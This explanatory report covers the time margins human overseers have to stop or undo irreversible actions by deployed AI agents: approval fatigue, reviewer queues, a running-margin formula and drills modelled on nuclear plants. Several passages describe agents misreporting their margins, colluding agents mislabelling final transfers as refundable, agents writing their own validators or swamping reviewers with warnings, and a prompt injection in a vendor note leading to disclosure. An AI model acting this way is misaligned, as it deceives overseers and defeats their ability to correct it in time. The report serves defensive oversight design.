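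The reviewers agreed closely on where the planted violations began, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement can be much lower when no violation has been planted. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) asked three people to mark where someone should have intervened in a real coding run of 56 actions. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, none of which was marked by all three, and their agreement was 0.05 on a similar scale. This is only one run, but it suggests that the first visible sign is partly a matter of opinion. Gu and colleagues also consider the first visible sign subjective, so they measure timing from the last preventable step.

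A language model also chose that step. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the monitors in the comparison, proposed the labels, and a separate model checked them. Gu and colleagues argue that the labels are sound because the share of harmful runs flagged in time closely matches the share flagged at all. A close match is evidence against labels that are too early, because those would make timely alarms count as late. But it doesn't rule out labels that are too late, which would make late alarms count as timely and bring the two shares even closer.

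In Shen and colleagues' restart experiments, both models and people placed some labels too late. Restarts could also expose late labels in *StepShield*, but its generated runs have no saved environment to restart.

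## How often deployed agents take irreversible actions and people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often agents in real use do something irreversible and how often people stop them, based on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Test sets for monitors can't be used to measure these rates, because their designers choose what share of the runs are harmful.

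### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic used data from its public API, through which other companies build agents on Claude, and from Claude Code, its own coding agent. The API data covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same task, so it could only study individual tool calls. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but nearly all of that work is software engineering.

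Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, and a Claude model classified each call in context, using the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. The model estimated that 0.8 per cent of the calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of all calls, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. The share of irreversible calls is far below the 21 per cent of available tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated irreversible, probably because most of the calls agents make are for reading and editing.

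In a sample of this size, 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 calls. If the model wrongly marked just 0.5 per cent of the reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up about 60 per cent of the 8,000. The model may also have missed some irreversible calls. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but it couldn't inspect customers' calls because of privacy constraints. It also couldn't tell real actions from tests, so some of the riskiest calls may have had no real effect.

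The 73 per cent is an upper limit. Anthropic checked the model's classifications by hand and found that it sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, for example when an agent was only moderating a message that someone had written. When it found no human involvement, it was nearly always right. Human involvement was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

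The overall percentages don't show how many irreversible calls had a person involved. About 270,000 calls appeared to have nobody involved, and anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 irreversible calls could be among them.

### The chance of an irreversible call in one task

If each call had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a task of n calls would be

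$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.008)^n$$

For 50 calls, this gives 33 per cent. Fifty calls is slightly more than a typical Claude Code session contains. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found an average of about 10 actions per user prompt and about four prompts in a typical session, based on about 400,000 sessions.

| Calls in the task | Chance of at least one irreversible call, if independent |
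|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 40 | 27% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 55% |

Real calls aren't independent. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls without an irreversible one, while an agent that answers customers may send an email in every task. Suppose 8 per cent of calls are irreversible in one task out of ten, and none in the other nine. The overall rate is still 0.8 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of 50-call tasks contain an irreversible call. If every task has 50 calls, the share of tasks containing an irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8 per cent, if every call in those tasks is irreversible, to 40 per cent, if each has exactly one, with the same overall rate.

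The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits files 200 times counts for far more than a billing agent that looks up an account and sends one invoice. Software engineering accounts for nearly half the calls, so the risk per task could be much higher in other kinds of work. To estimate that risk, a deployer would have to count irreversible calls per task in its own logs.

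### Longer turns and fewer approvals

In Claude Code, a turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

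*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the software analytics vendor behind jellyfishresearch, used records from client companies. The vendor's method rounds run times up to at least one minute, so the median shows only that half the runs were very short.

| Claude Code data | Median length | 99.9th percentile | Turns that users interrupted |
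|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 45 s | Over 45 min at its peak | 5–9% |
| Baumann and colleagues | 20 s | 55 min | 4.5% |
| jellyfishresearch | 1 min | 94 min | Not measured |

In Anthropic's data, users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9 per cent. Use of full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking, also rose with experience, from about 20 per cent of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent among those with 750.

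These approval figures describe an older version of the product, which by default asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most subscription plans would instead use an automated check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Before the change, 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission prompts.

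### Interrupting more or checking less

Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

The same figures are also consistent with a loss of oversight. A user who turns on automatic approval no longer checks actions before they happen, and may interrupt only after the damage is done. More mistakes then progress far enough to need interrupting, so the interruption rate could rise even if users paid no more attention than before. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

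Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but the categories don't distinguish stopping a harmful action, such as a deletion, from interrupting out of impatience.

Baumann and colleagues found that users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts, ten times as often as they interrupted it during a turn. Objecting after a turn works well for code, because a developer can usually discard a bad edit, but it is too late if the agent has already emailed a customer.

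An agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in Baumann and colleagues' data, it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The developers in that data are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, which may explain part of the difference. Deployers can't assume that an agent will ask before it takes an irreversible action.

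### Approval fatigue

Users lose less protection by turning off approval prompts if they weren't reading them carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity called approval fatigue a core vulnerability in their replies to a US government consultation.

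Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, which suggests they read plans more critically than single commands.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences. Anthropic published the result to support its new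 default, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

None of the testers was short of time, because the command would not run until they answered. The 86 per cent who approved it either missed the problem or did not act on it. Counting only the response times of those who refused would therefore suggest that testers had ample time to intervene, even though most of them failed to stop the command.

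Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how long people take to decide whether to approve an agent's actions. In a simulated day, an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action spent an average of 142 seconds on all the prompts, or about 8 seconds on each. They approved 40 per cent of the out-of-scope actions, and 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

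Fewer prompts didn't solve the problem. Another group saw only the ten actions a model had selected for review, including all seven out-of-scope ones. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt but approved 46 per cent of the out-of-scope actions. A third group set their own rules in advance, mostly chose "ask", and approved 67 per cent of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. The participants had no software background and nothing real was at stake, so the percentages may not apply to an engineer protecting a live database.

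Some approval prompts give users little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains.

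Automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the agent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. How closely people examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, but also on time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

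These results weaken the case that automatic approval removes a strong safeguard, but they don't show that experienced users compensate by watching the agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation erodes the skills and awareness an overseer needs to intervene. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation. Anthropic's interruption rates can't be used to test the claim because they don't measure how many problems users missed.

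### What overseers need in order to step in on time

In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of oversight in a computational biology laboratory. It concludes that people need enough knowledge of the system, a clear enough view of what it is doing and real control over it before they can intervene in time. Summer Yue could see that her agent was clearing out her inbox, but she could not control it from her phone.

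In the laboratory, overseers often could not see clearly what the agent was doing. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged the data for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all, and by chance its answer fell within the accepted range, so an overseer who checked only the result would have had no reason to intervene. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps afterward.

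Reading everything an agent writes isn't practical while it is working. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. At 240 words a minute, reading those messages would take half an hour.

A well-chosen cue can shorten the time a person needs to notice an error. One researcher in the laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which alternate when it walks. If the two lines didn't alternate, he could see at a glance that something was wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, so a quick check catches only some errors. The team ran its agents and examined the records later, so it didn't measure how quickly people respond when watching live.

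### The missing response times

An interruption rate, like a monitor's accuracy, doesn't measure whether people intervened in time. A user who stops the agent two seconds before it sends a wrong email counts the same as one who stops it ten seconds after.

The length of a turn doesn't show whether a user had time to intervene. In a 45-second turn, a user who sees a problem in the agent's first step and needs 40 seconds to stop it can prevent only what happens in the last 5 seconds. A 45-minute turn leaves more time, but the user may be doing something else. In 83 per cent of the longest turns in jellyfishresearch's data, people were active for at most 30 per cent of the time. The records don't show whether a user was interrupting the agent or adding information.

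Other published times measure decisions about work that waits for an answer. Yan's 8 seconds start when a prompt appears, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem without one. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied performance fixes that coding agents proposed to software projects. The median time was 1.2 hours to acceptance and 24.3 hours to rejection. Nobody may have been looking at the fixes for most of that time, and some rejections came from an agent's inactivity rule. A proposed fix doesn't change the project until someone accepts it, so a slow reviewer delays the work but doesn't miss a deadline.

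To compare the two explanations for Anthropic's figures, researchers would need to know when a problem first became visible, when the user tried to stop the agent, when its effects ceased and whether an irreversible call ran during that time. They would also need to count the problems where nobody interrupted the agent. If experienced users stop irreversible mistakes at least as often as new users refuse them at a prompt, interrupting is an adequate substitute for approval. If most of their interruptions come after the irreversible call, the rise from 5 to 9 per cent adds little protection.

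## Calculating a running margin for a deployed agent

Anthropic timed turns, but many other measures count steps or compare states. The measures also differ in who must carry out the recovery.

| Measure | What it measures | Who must recover or intervene | What a time margin still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | A state: how easily the agent can get from it to others | The agent | What overseers could restore, and by when |
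| Waghmare and Sufi's classes | A state: what it takes to undo a tool call's effect | A named principal | The undo window and the repair time |
| Shen and colleagues' point of no return | A step | The same agent, restarted | Clock time and the overseers' own recovery procedure |
| *StepShield*'s Early Intervention Rate | A step | The monitor or operator who stops the agent | The response time, and whether stopping still helps |
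| Time to react, in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* | A clock | The car or its driver | The time the driver needs |
| Anthropic's turn lengths | A clock | The user | When the problem appeared and when it became irreversible |
| The PocketOS timeline | A clock | Railway, the hosting provider | An estimate made before the loss |

None of these methods gives a deployer the time margin of an agent while it is working, and some are too slow to use live. Shen and colleagues needed hundreds of restarts for each run, so a test like theirs can establish a deadline in advance but can't keep up with a working agent.

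### Combining the measures

A deployer could combine parts of these measures into a running margin that the harness updates as the agent works. The following procedure is a synthesis, not an established standard:

1. List the agent's pending actions and the completed ones that someone could still undo.
2. For each action, list the ways to stop or undo it and find the deadline for each.
3. From the time left before each deadline, subtract a high percentile of the time required.
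4. For each action, keep the method that leaves the most time.
5. Report the smallest result across all actions.

At time t, the running margin is

$$M(t) = \min_i \max_k \bigl[ D_{ik} - t - Q_{95}(T_{ik}) \bigr]$$

Here D is the deadline for stopping or undoing action i by method k, and T is the time required to do so. Q₉₅ is the time within which overseers finish in 95 per cent of cases.

Taking the maximum across methods means that an action is safe if at least one method leaves enough time. For example, an agent can be allowed to delete a folder before anyone can react if the storage service keeps deleted folders for a week. The calculation then takes the minimum across actions because a comfortable margin on one action doesn't make up for a negative margin on another.

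*The Controllability Trap* uses a minimum for a similar reason. Its Control Quality Score is the lowest of six measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, including how far the agent changes its behaviour when corrected, how recently it reported its state and how much of its irreversibility budget remains. Below 0.6 the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it switches to a predefined safe behaviour. In a worked scenario, false sensor data and a partly ignored correction lower the score of a group of surveillance drones from 0.92 to 0.58 in 28 minutes. A deployer could attach similar restrictions to a running margin. The score isn't a time margin, because it doesn't compare a deadline with the time the commander needs to respond.

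The 95th percentile of the time required is a better figure to subtract than the median, because overseers with a margin of zero would then be late in one case out of 20 instead of half the time. For severe harms, a deployer might choose the 99th. Timing the whole response, from noticing the problem to finishing the repair, is best because adding up the 95th percentiles of separate stages usually overstates the 95th percentile for the whole response.

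The margin needs continual updating, like the last safe intervention time in *The Safety Shell*. Before each call, the harness also has to calculate what the margin would be if the call ran, because the call might end the undo window of an earlier action.

### A deletion, a payment and an email

Suppose a monitor alerts a reviewer as soon as an agent takes or schedules a consequential action, 95 per cent of reviews take at most eight minutes, and the times for stopping and repairing are fixed. The agent deleted a folder ten minutes ago, has scheduled a payment for 15 minutes from now and has just queued an email.

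| Action | Time available | Review | Stop or repair | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a 48-hour undo window | 47 h 50 min | 8 min | 2 h | 45 h 42 min |
| Payment | 15 min | 8 min | 1 min | 6 min |
| Email | 40 s | 8 min | Immediate | −7 min 20 s |

The running margin is minus 7 minutes 20 seconds. Averaging the three margins would hide this problem, because the average is more than 15 hours.

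The company can't realistically cut its review time from eight minutes to 40 seconds, so the mail queue has to hold the email until a reviewer releases it. The hold must be automatic, because a person would have only the same 40 seconds to decide whether to place it. With the email on hold, the running margin rises to six minutes, which is the payment's margin.

The reviewer should then look at the payment first. If she starts with the email and spends eight minutes on each, she won't be ready to cancel the payment until 17 minutes have passed, two minutes after it left. The deletion can wait, and so can the email, unless delaying it causes harm.

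The margin falls by a minute each minute until someone starts the review. If the reviewer starts after two minutes, the margin is four minutes and stays close to that while she works, because the time available and the time she still needs fall together. If she hasn't decided after eight minutes, the harness should estimate her remaining time from past reviews that also took more than eight minutes, rather than assume she is about to finish. If nobody has started after six minutes, the margin is zero, and the harness should put the payment on hold as well.

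The deletion's large margin depends on two assumptions: that the restoration has to finish within the 48 hours, and that the monitor raises the alarm immediately. If the restoration only has to start within the 48 hours, the margin is 47 hours 42 minutes. If the company finds wrong deletions only through a weekly check, noticing one could take seven days, and the margin would be about minus five days.

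### When reviewers are busy

The eight-minute figure applies only when a reviewer is free. If an alert waits in line for more than six minutes, the payment has no margin left.

In the simplest queueing model, alerts arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The average time from alert to decision, including the wait, is

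$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where λ is the number of alerts per hour and μ is the number of reviews the reviewer could complete in an hour of steady work. If reviews take five minutes on average, μ is 12. The last column of the table applies the model to the payment, which the reviewer must decide on within 14 minutes to leave a minute for cancelling it.

| Alerts per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to decision | 95th percentile | Payment decisions that come too late |
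|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 min | 30 min | 25% |
| 8 | 67% | 15 min | 45 min | 39% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 min | 90 min | 63% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 min | 3 h | 79% |

Increasing the alert rate from six an hour to ten triples the average time to a decision. At 12 an hour, the queue would grow without limit. Even at six an hour, when the reviewer is idle half the time, a quarter of the payment decisions would come too late, although the average decision time leaves four minutes to spare.

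With ten alerts an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average time per alert from 30 minutes to about six. Putting urgent alerts first would also help, even with only one reviewer. If one alert in ten is urgent, urgent alerts would take about nine and a half minutes on average, and the others would take slightly longer than before.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for enforcing rules while an agent runs, comes closest to calculating a running margin. It compares the average wait for a reviewer with the action's "reversibility window", the time in which someone can undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer, the deployer has to add reviewers, change the rule that sends cases to them or block the action. In the paper's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system denies it if no decision arrives.

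The average wait is too lenient a test because it leaves out the review time and the chance of an unusually long wait. With one reviewer, five-minute reviews and six orders an hour, the average wait before a review starts is five minutes, half of the 600 seconds, but about 37 per cent of orders would still be undecided after 600 seconds if none left the queue. Besanson also lists escalating earlier as a remedy, but notes that stricter rules send reviewers more cases. Escalating earlier therefore helps only if the time gained exceeds the extra wait caused by the longer queue.

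Overloaded reviewers may also start checking less. In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer short of time does best by letting more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked and spending less effort on the rest. The queue could then look normal while the quality of review declines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, the number of approvals per hour and how often reviewers overrule the agent. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Pausing an agent stops new alerts, but the time left to undo its earlier deletions keeps running out.

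### Unknown deadlines and disclosures

The harness can't calculate a margin for a call with an unknown effect. Before such a call runs, it is safest to assume that nobody can undo it, so the harness should hold the call. After the call has run, the same assumption could make overseers give up too soon. The PocketOS deletion looked final, but Railway had another copy of the data. The display should therefore show "unknown" beside the smallest known margin, and someone should be assigned to find the deadline for undoing the call.

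If the connection drops during a payment, the harness may have no record of whether the money left the account. It can list the payment as both pending and completed until the bank confirms what happened.

Some deadlines depend on an event, not a fixed time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, an agent's update became final before the tool reported back, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. A saved copy could restore the old value, but only until someone else changed the same row. A deployer can estimate such a deadline from its logs. If colleagues change 5 per cent of the rows an agent edits within 12 minutes of its edit, the deployer could use 12 minutes as the time available. Choosing a low percentile for the time available is cautious, like choosing a high one for the time required, because both make it less likely that the deployer overestimates the margin.

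A disclosure has no undo window, so its deadline is the moment an outsider gains access to the information. The harness may not recognise a disclosure from the call alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable.

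Their monitor records what each file was made from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to produce it, so the record connects the attachment to the raw rows. A harness with this record could hold the message and give it the deadline for a disclosure. In tests, however, the monitor missed 11 per cent of 120 violations.

Once an outsider has the information, the deployer should take the disclosure out of the running margin and record it as a loss. Otherwise the disclosure's margin would keep falling, remain the minimum and hide the next deadline. Any containment that is still possible, such as replacing a stolen password before someone uses it again, gets a separate entry.

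### Several agents at once

Several agents can each have a positive margin even when their overseers can't act on all of the agents in time. Suppose ten agents each schedule a payment for 15 minutes from now. Each payment has a margin of six minutes, but if every review takes eight, one reviewer can stop only the first. A deployer therefore needs a single queue for all agents that share reviewers, and has to subtract the time each action will wait from its margin. A command that pauses every payment would protect all ten with one decision.

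Agents may well act at the same moment, which the simple queueing model doesn't allow for. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) analysed test runs in which different agents came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84 per cent of the agents in a group took the same kind of outside action. If such an event produces 12 alerts at once, the last decision comes after an hour, even if the queue was otherwise empty.

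Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company with a daily risk limit of $250,000. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy, every order passed its own check, but the total risk averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit. An automatic breaker was set to stop all buying once losses reached the limit, but when information about losses arrived late, they rose to 2.2 times the limit.

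A running margin doesn't limit total losses, since 50 orders could each leave time to cancel and still add up to more than the company can afford to lose. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a budget that estimates how much the company would lose on each order after recovery, adds up the estimates across agents and blocks the next order before the total exceeds a set limit. The budget kept all 300 simulated runs of the 50-agent case within the limit.

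Mass failures can also make recovery harder. When the simulated price alert reduced the share of money recovered from 75 to 25 per cent, the budget failed in 59 per cent of runs because it was based on separate estimates of each loss. A provider that restores one database in two hours may need days to restore 50, so a deployer shouldn't rely on the time for a single repair when many agents could make the same mistake.

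### Approving every irreversible action first

A time margin may be unnecessary for actions that can wait and that the harness recognises as irreversible, provided people approve each one before it runs, because a call that waits for approval has no deadline. *Revisable by Design* supports this approach by showing that once an agent has taken an action that has no exact inverse and turns out to be wrong, a better model or planner can't remove the need to compensate for it. Designers can only change the tools or arrange for irreversible steps to come later.

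However, reversible actions have deadlines too. Under this rule the agent could delete the folder in the example without approval, and the deletion would become permanent after 48 hours if nobody noticed. The company would still need to know whether it could find and repair the mistake in time.

Reviewers also approve harmful actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 proposed actions, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval prompt.

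| What the prompt showed | Median decision time | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 16 s | 55% | 92% |
| The exact details of the call | 23 s | 43% | 90% |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 s | 33% | 88% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 33 s | 24% | 86% |

The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, but even with the best prompt, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. They may do worse in real work, where unsafe requests are much rarer and less expected. An undo window lets overseers reverse a wrongly approved action, and a margin shows whether they could do so in time.

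Asking a reviewer for approval too often can make the reviews worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 cases perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further case. When the system sent the reviewer all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent 64 per cent of the actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, including those the reviewer never saw. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people. Anthropic warns that requiring approval for every action would add friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits".

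Approving only irreversible actions should cause less fatigue, but the number of requests depends on where a deployer draws the line. At the 0.8 per cent rate in Anthropic's sample, 1,000 calls would lead to eight requests. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have required approval for 22 per cent of the 8,761 calls in their runs without an attack. Their gate also covers compensable actions, actions that are hard to recover from and possible leaks, and the agents in the two samples were doing different kinds of work.

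A running margin can help determine which calls to hold. The harness holds any call that would make the margin negative and lets the others run while overseers still have time to undo them. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether someone can reverse an action, and a prompt could also give the deadline for reversing it. Monitoring has to continue after a refusal. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach.

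### Keeping the agent away from its own margin

An agent that reports its own margin could overstate it, deliberately or by mistake. It might leave out a job it has handed to another agent, or describe a final payment as refundable. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulations, colluding agents labelled final transfers as refundable, moved $1.0 million and broke the $250,000 limit in 77 per cent of runs. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a system may also write the validation used to justify its own action. Of the 63 public documents they examined, only four clearly showed that the validator was independent.

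The data should therefore come from software that the agent can't change. The recorder in Hossain and colleagues' system captures the agent's calls and their effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design works out the type of each action from the tool, the address it contacts and the receipt returned. If it can't identify the type, it uses the most severe one that fits. This still requires trust in whoever writes and checks the list of types. Any restriction triggered by a low margin also has to work from outside the agent, for example by removing its access to certain tools.

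Rewarding an agent for a large margin would be risky even with accurate records. The agent could schedule a harmful action for next week instead of today, which adds days to the margin without making the action any safer. It could also learn to write prompts that people answer quickly. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the prompt people answered fastest also led to the most unsafe approvals, so a shorter review time would increase the margin while making oversight worse. Managers with a margin target would have the same incentives. A deployer should report reviewers' error rates alongside the margin.

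The agent may still have useful information, such as which calls it plans to make next. The harness can accept this information only when it makes the margin smaller. But an agent could then overwhelm reviewers with warnings. In another of Turan's simulations, 50 harmless actions came before a malicious one. The tired reviewer approved the malicious action 40 per cent of the time when the system sent most routine actions for review, but the reviewer always caught it when the system sent about a quarter of them. A sudden large increase in warnings is a reason to pause the agent, which takes one decision instead of 50.

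## Testing whether a reported margin can be trusted

A running margin is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If a backup turns out to be unusable, or a reviewer takes 20 minutes instead of eight, the harness may keep displaying a positive margin until it is too late to intervene. Nuclear regulators faced the same problem when power plants proposed relying on people rather than barriers to protect a reactor during a fire.

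### How nuclear plants test their crews

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged cables for both the main and backup equipment used to shut the plant down safely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to separate such cables with fire barriers or distance. Some plants planned instead to send operators to work the valves and switches by hand. The NRC's 2007 guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, explains how to judge whether such a plan is good enough.

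The plant first calculates how long operators would have before the fire caused serious trouble, using cautious assumptions about how fast it spreads. A crew then carries out the whole response against the clock, from the first sign of fire to the check that the equipment has responded. Finally, the plant adds time for whatever the demonstration couldn't reproduce, such as smoke, noise, water on the floor and fear. The plan passes if

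$$T_{\text{demonstrated}} + T_{\text{extra}} \le T_{\text{available}}$$

Several rules keep the demonstration from looking better than a real response. The plant picks the crew at random and can't choose only from crews that have just been trained. Nobody may gather the tools beforehand. Operators start from where they would normally be, and if the plant's valves tend to stick, the plant has to assume a stiff one in the demonstration. If the crew is too slow, the plant can reorganise the work and try again, or go back to fire barriers.

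In 2004, the NRC convened six experts to estimate how much extra time to add to a demonstrated time. In their first example, a fire could open relief valves and let coolant escape, so an operator had to pull fuses to cut power to the valves. This took nine minutes in a demonstration, and 20 were available. The experts first proposed adding anywhere from one to 30 minutes. After discussing their reasons, they proposed adding nine to 18. Most were close to nine, which would double the demonstrated time to 18 minutes and leave two to spare.

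After three more examples, the panel agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. The NRC presents this as an illustration, not a rule. The panel had looked for data on how much longer real responses take and found none it could use directly. The guide also warns that one dominant member can sway such a panel. The expert who first added one minute ended up at ten, which could reflect better reasoning or pressure to agree.

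The panel wanted high confidence that crews would rarely fail, for example 95 per cent confidence that a crew would fail at most once in 100 attempts. Showing that by repetition alone would take 299 consecutive successful demonstrations. The guide instead calls for at least one demonstration and relies on judgment for the rest. Plants have used this approach, as in *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation of its own procedures. A later American Nuclear Society standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers tracking the required times, which matters because staff and equipment change.

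### Three tests for agents

A deployer can rehearse far more often than a nuclear plant can, because deleting a test file takes less effort than simulating a fire. The following tests adapt the nuclear method to agents. Like the running margin, they are a synthesis, not an established standard.

| Test | Setup | Measurement | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore drill | Delete test data the way the agent would, then restore it late in the undo window | Time until someone has checked that the data is complete and usable | The data is missing or wrong, or the restoration finishes too late |
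| Unannounced alarm | Send a realistic alert to whoever is on duty, at a random time | Time from the alert until the stop takes effect, and whether the decision was right | No answer, a wrong decision, or a response slower than the margin assumes |
| Planted harmful action | Insert a harmless imitation of a harmful call into a working agent's queue | The margin reported at the start, and whether overseers met the deadline | The margin was positive but overseers were too late |

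### Restore drills

A restore drill checks whether deleted data can be recovered within the reported undo window. The tester creates data in the same service and on the same plan as the live data, then deletes it with the agent's credentials and through the interface the agent uses. A test through Railway's dashboard, for example, would have missed that the 48-hour window didn't cover deletions made the way the PocketOS agent made them.

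Some drills should also start late in the window, because restoring a file ten minutes after its deletion doesn't show that anyone could restore it nearly two days later. If the window is 48 hours and the margin allows two hours for the repair, some drills should start at about hour 46. The person who would be on call has to do the repair, with only the access she would have in a real incident.

The test data should be about as large as the real data, since ten rows can be restored much faster than ten million. The tester should restore the data to a separate location to avoid overwriting anyone's current work. This test leaves out the last step, switching the live service to the restored copy, so the deployer has to time that step separately or estimate it.

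### Unannounced alarms

An unannounced drill measures how long reviewers take to respond. The alert arrives through the usual channel and describes a realistic action, and the reviewer has to handle it alongside everything else in the queue. If agents work around the clock, drills should also happen at night and on weekends. About three-quarters of the hours in a week fall outside a 40-hour working week, and Hugging Face's attackers were busiest on a Saturday.

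The tester records when the system sent the alert, when the reviewer opened it, when she could say what was wrong, when she gave the stop command and when the effects ended. The separate times show what to fix. A reviewer who opens alerts late may need a louder pager, while one who opens them immediately but spends ten minutes looking for the right log needs a better display.

Some alerts should describe harmless actions. Otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by stopping every action without reading the alerts. An unanswered alert counts as a failure, and the tester must keep it in the results even though it has no response time. Wrong approvals also count as failures, however fast they were.

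The margin is based on the 95th percentile of response times, so one slow response is a failed drill but doesn't prove that the figure is wrong. Several slow responses in a short series of drills suggest that it is wrong.

### Planted harmful actions

The first two tests check parts of the response, but the whole response can be too slow even if each part works. To test the whole response, the tester has the harness insert a call that looks harmful but isn't, such as a payment to another of the company's own accounts. In this third test, the monitor has to detect the call without anyone raising the alarm by hand.

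Suppose the tester plants a €1 payment at 10:00, scheduled to leave at 10:15. As in the earlier example, the harness allows eight minutes for review and one for cancelling, and reports a six-minute margin.

| Stage | Assumed by the harness | Measured |
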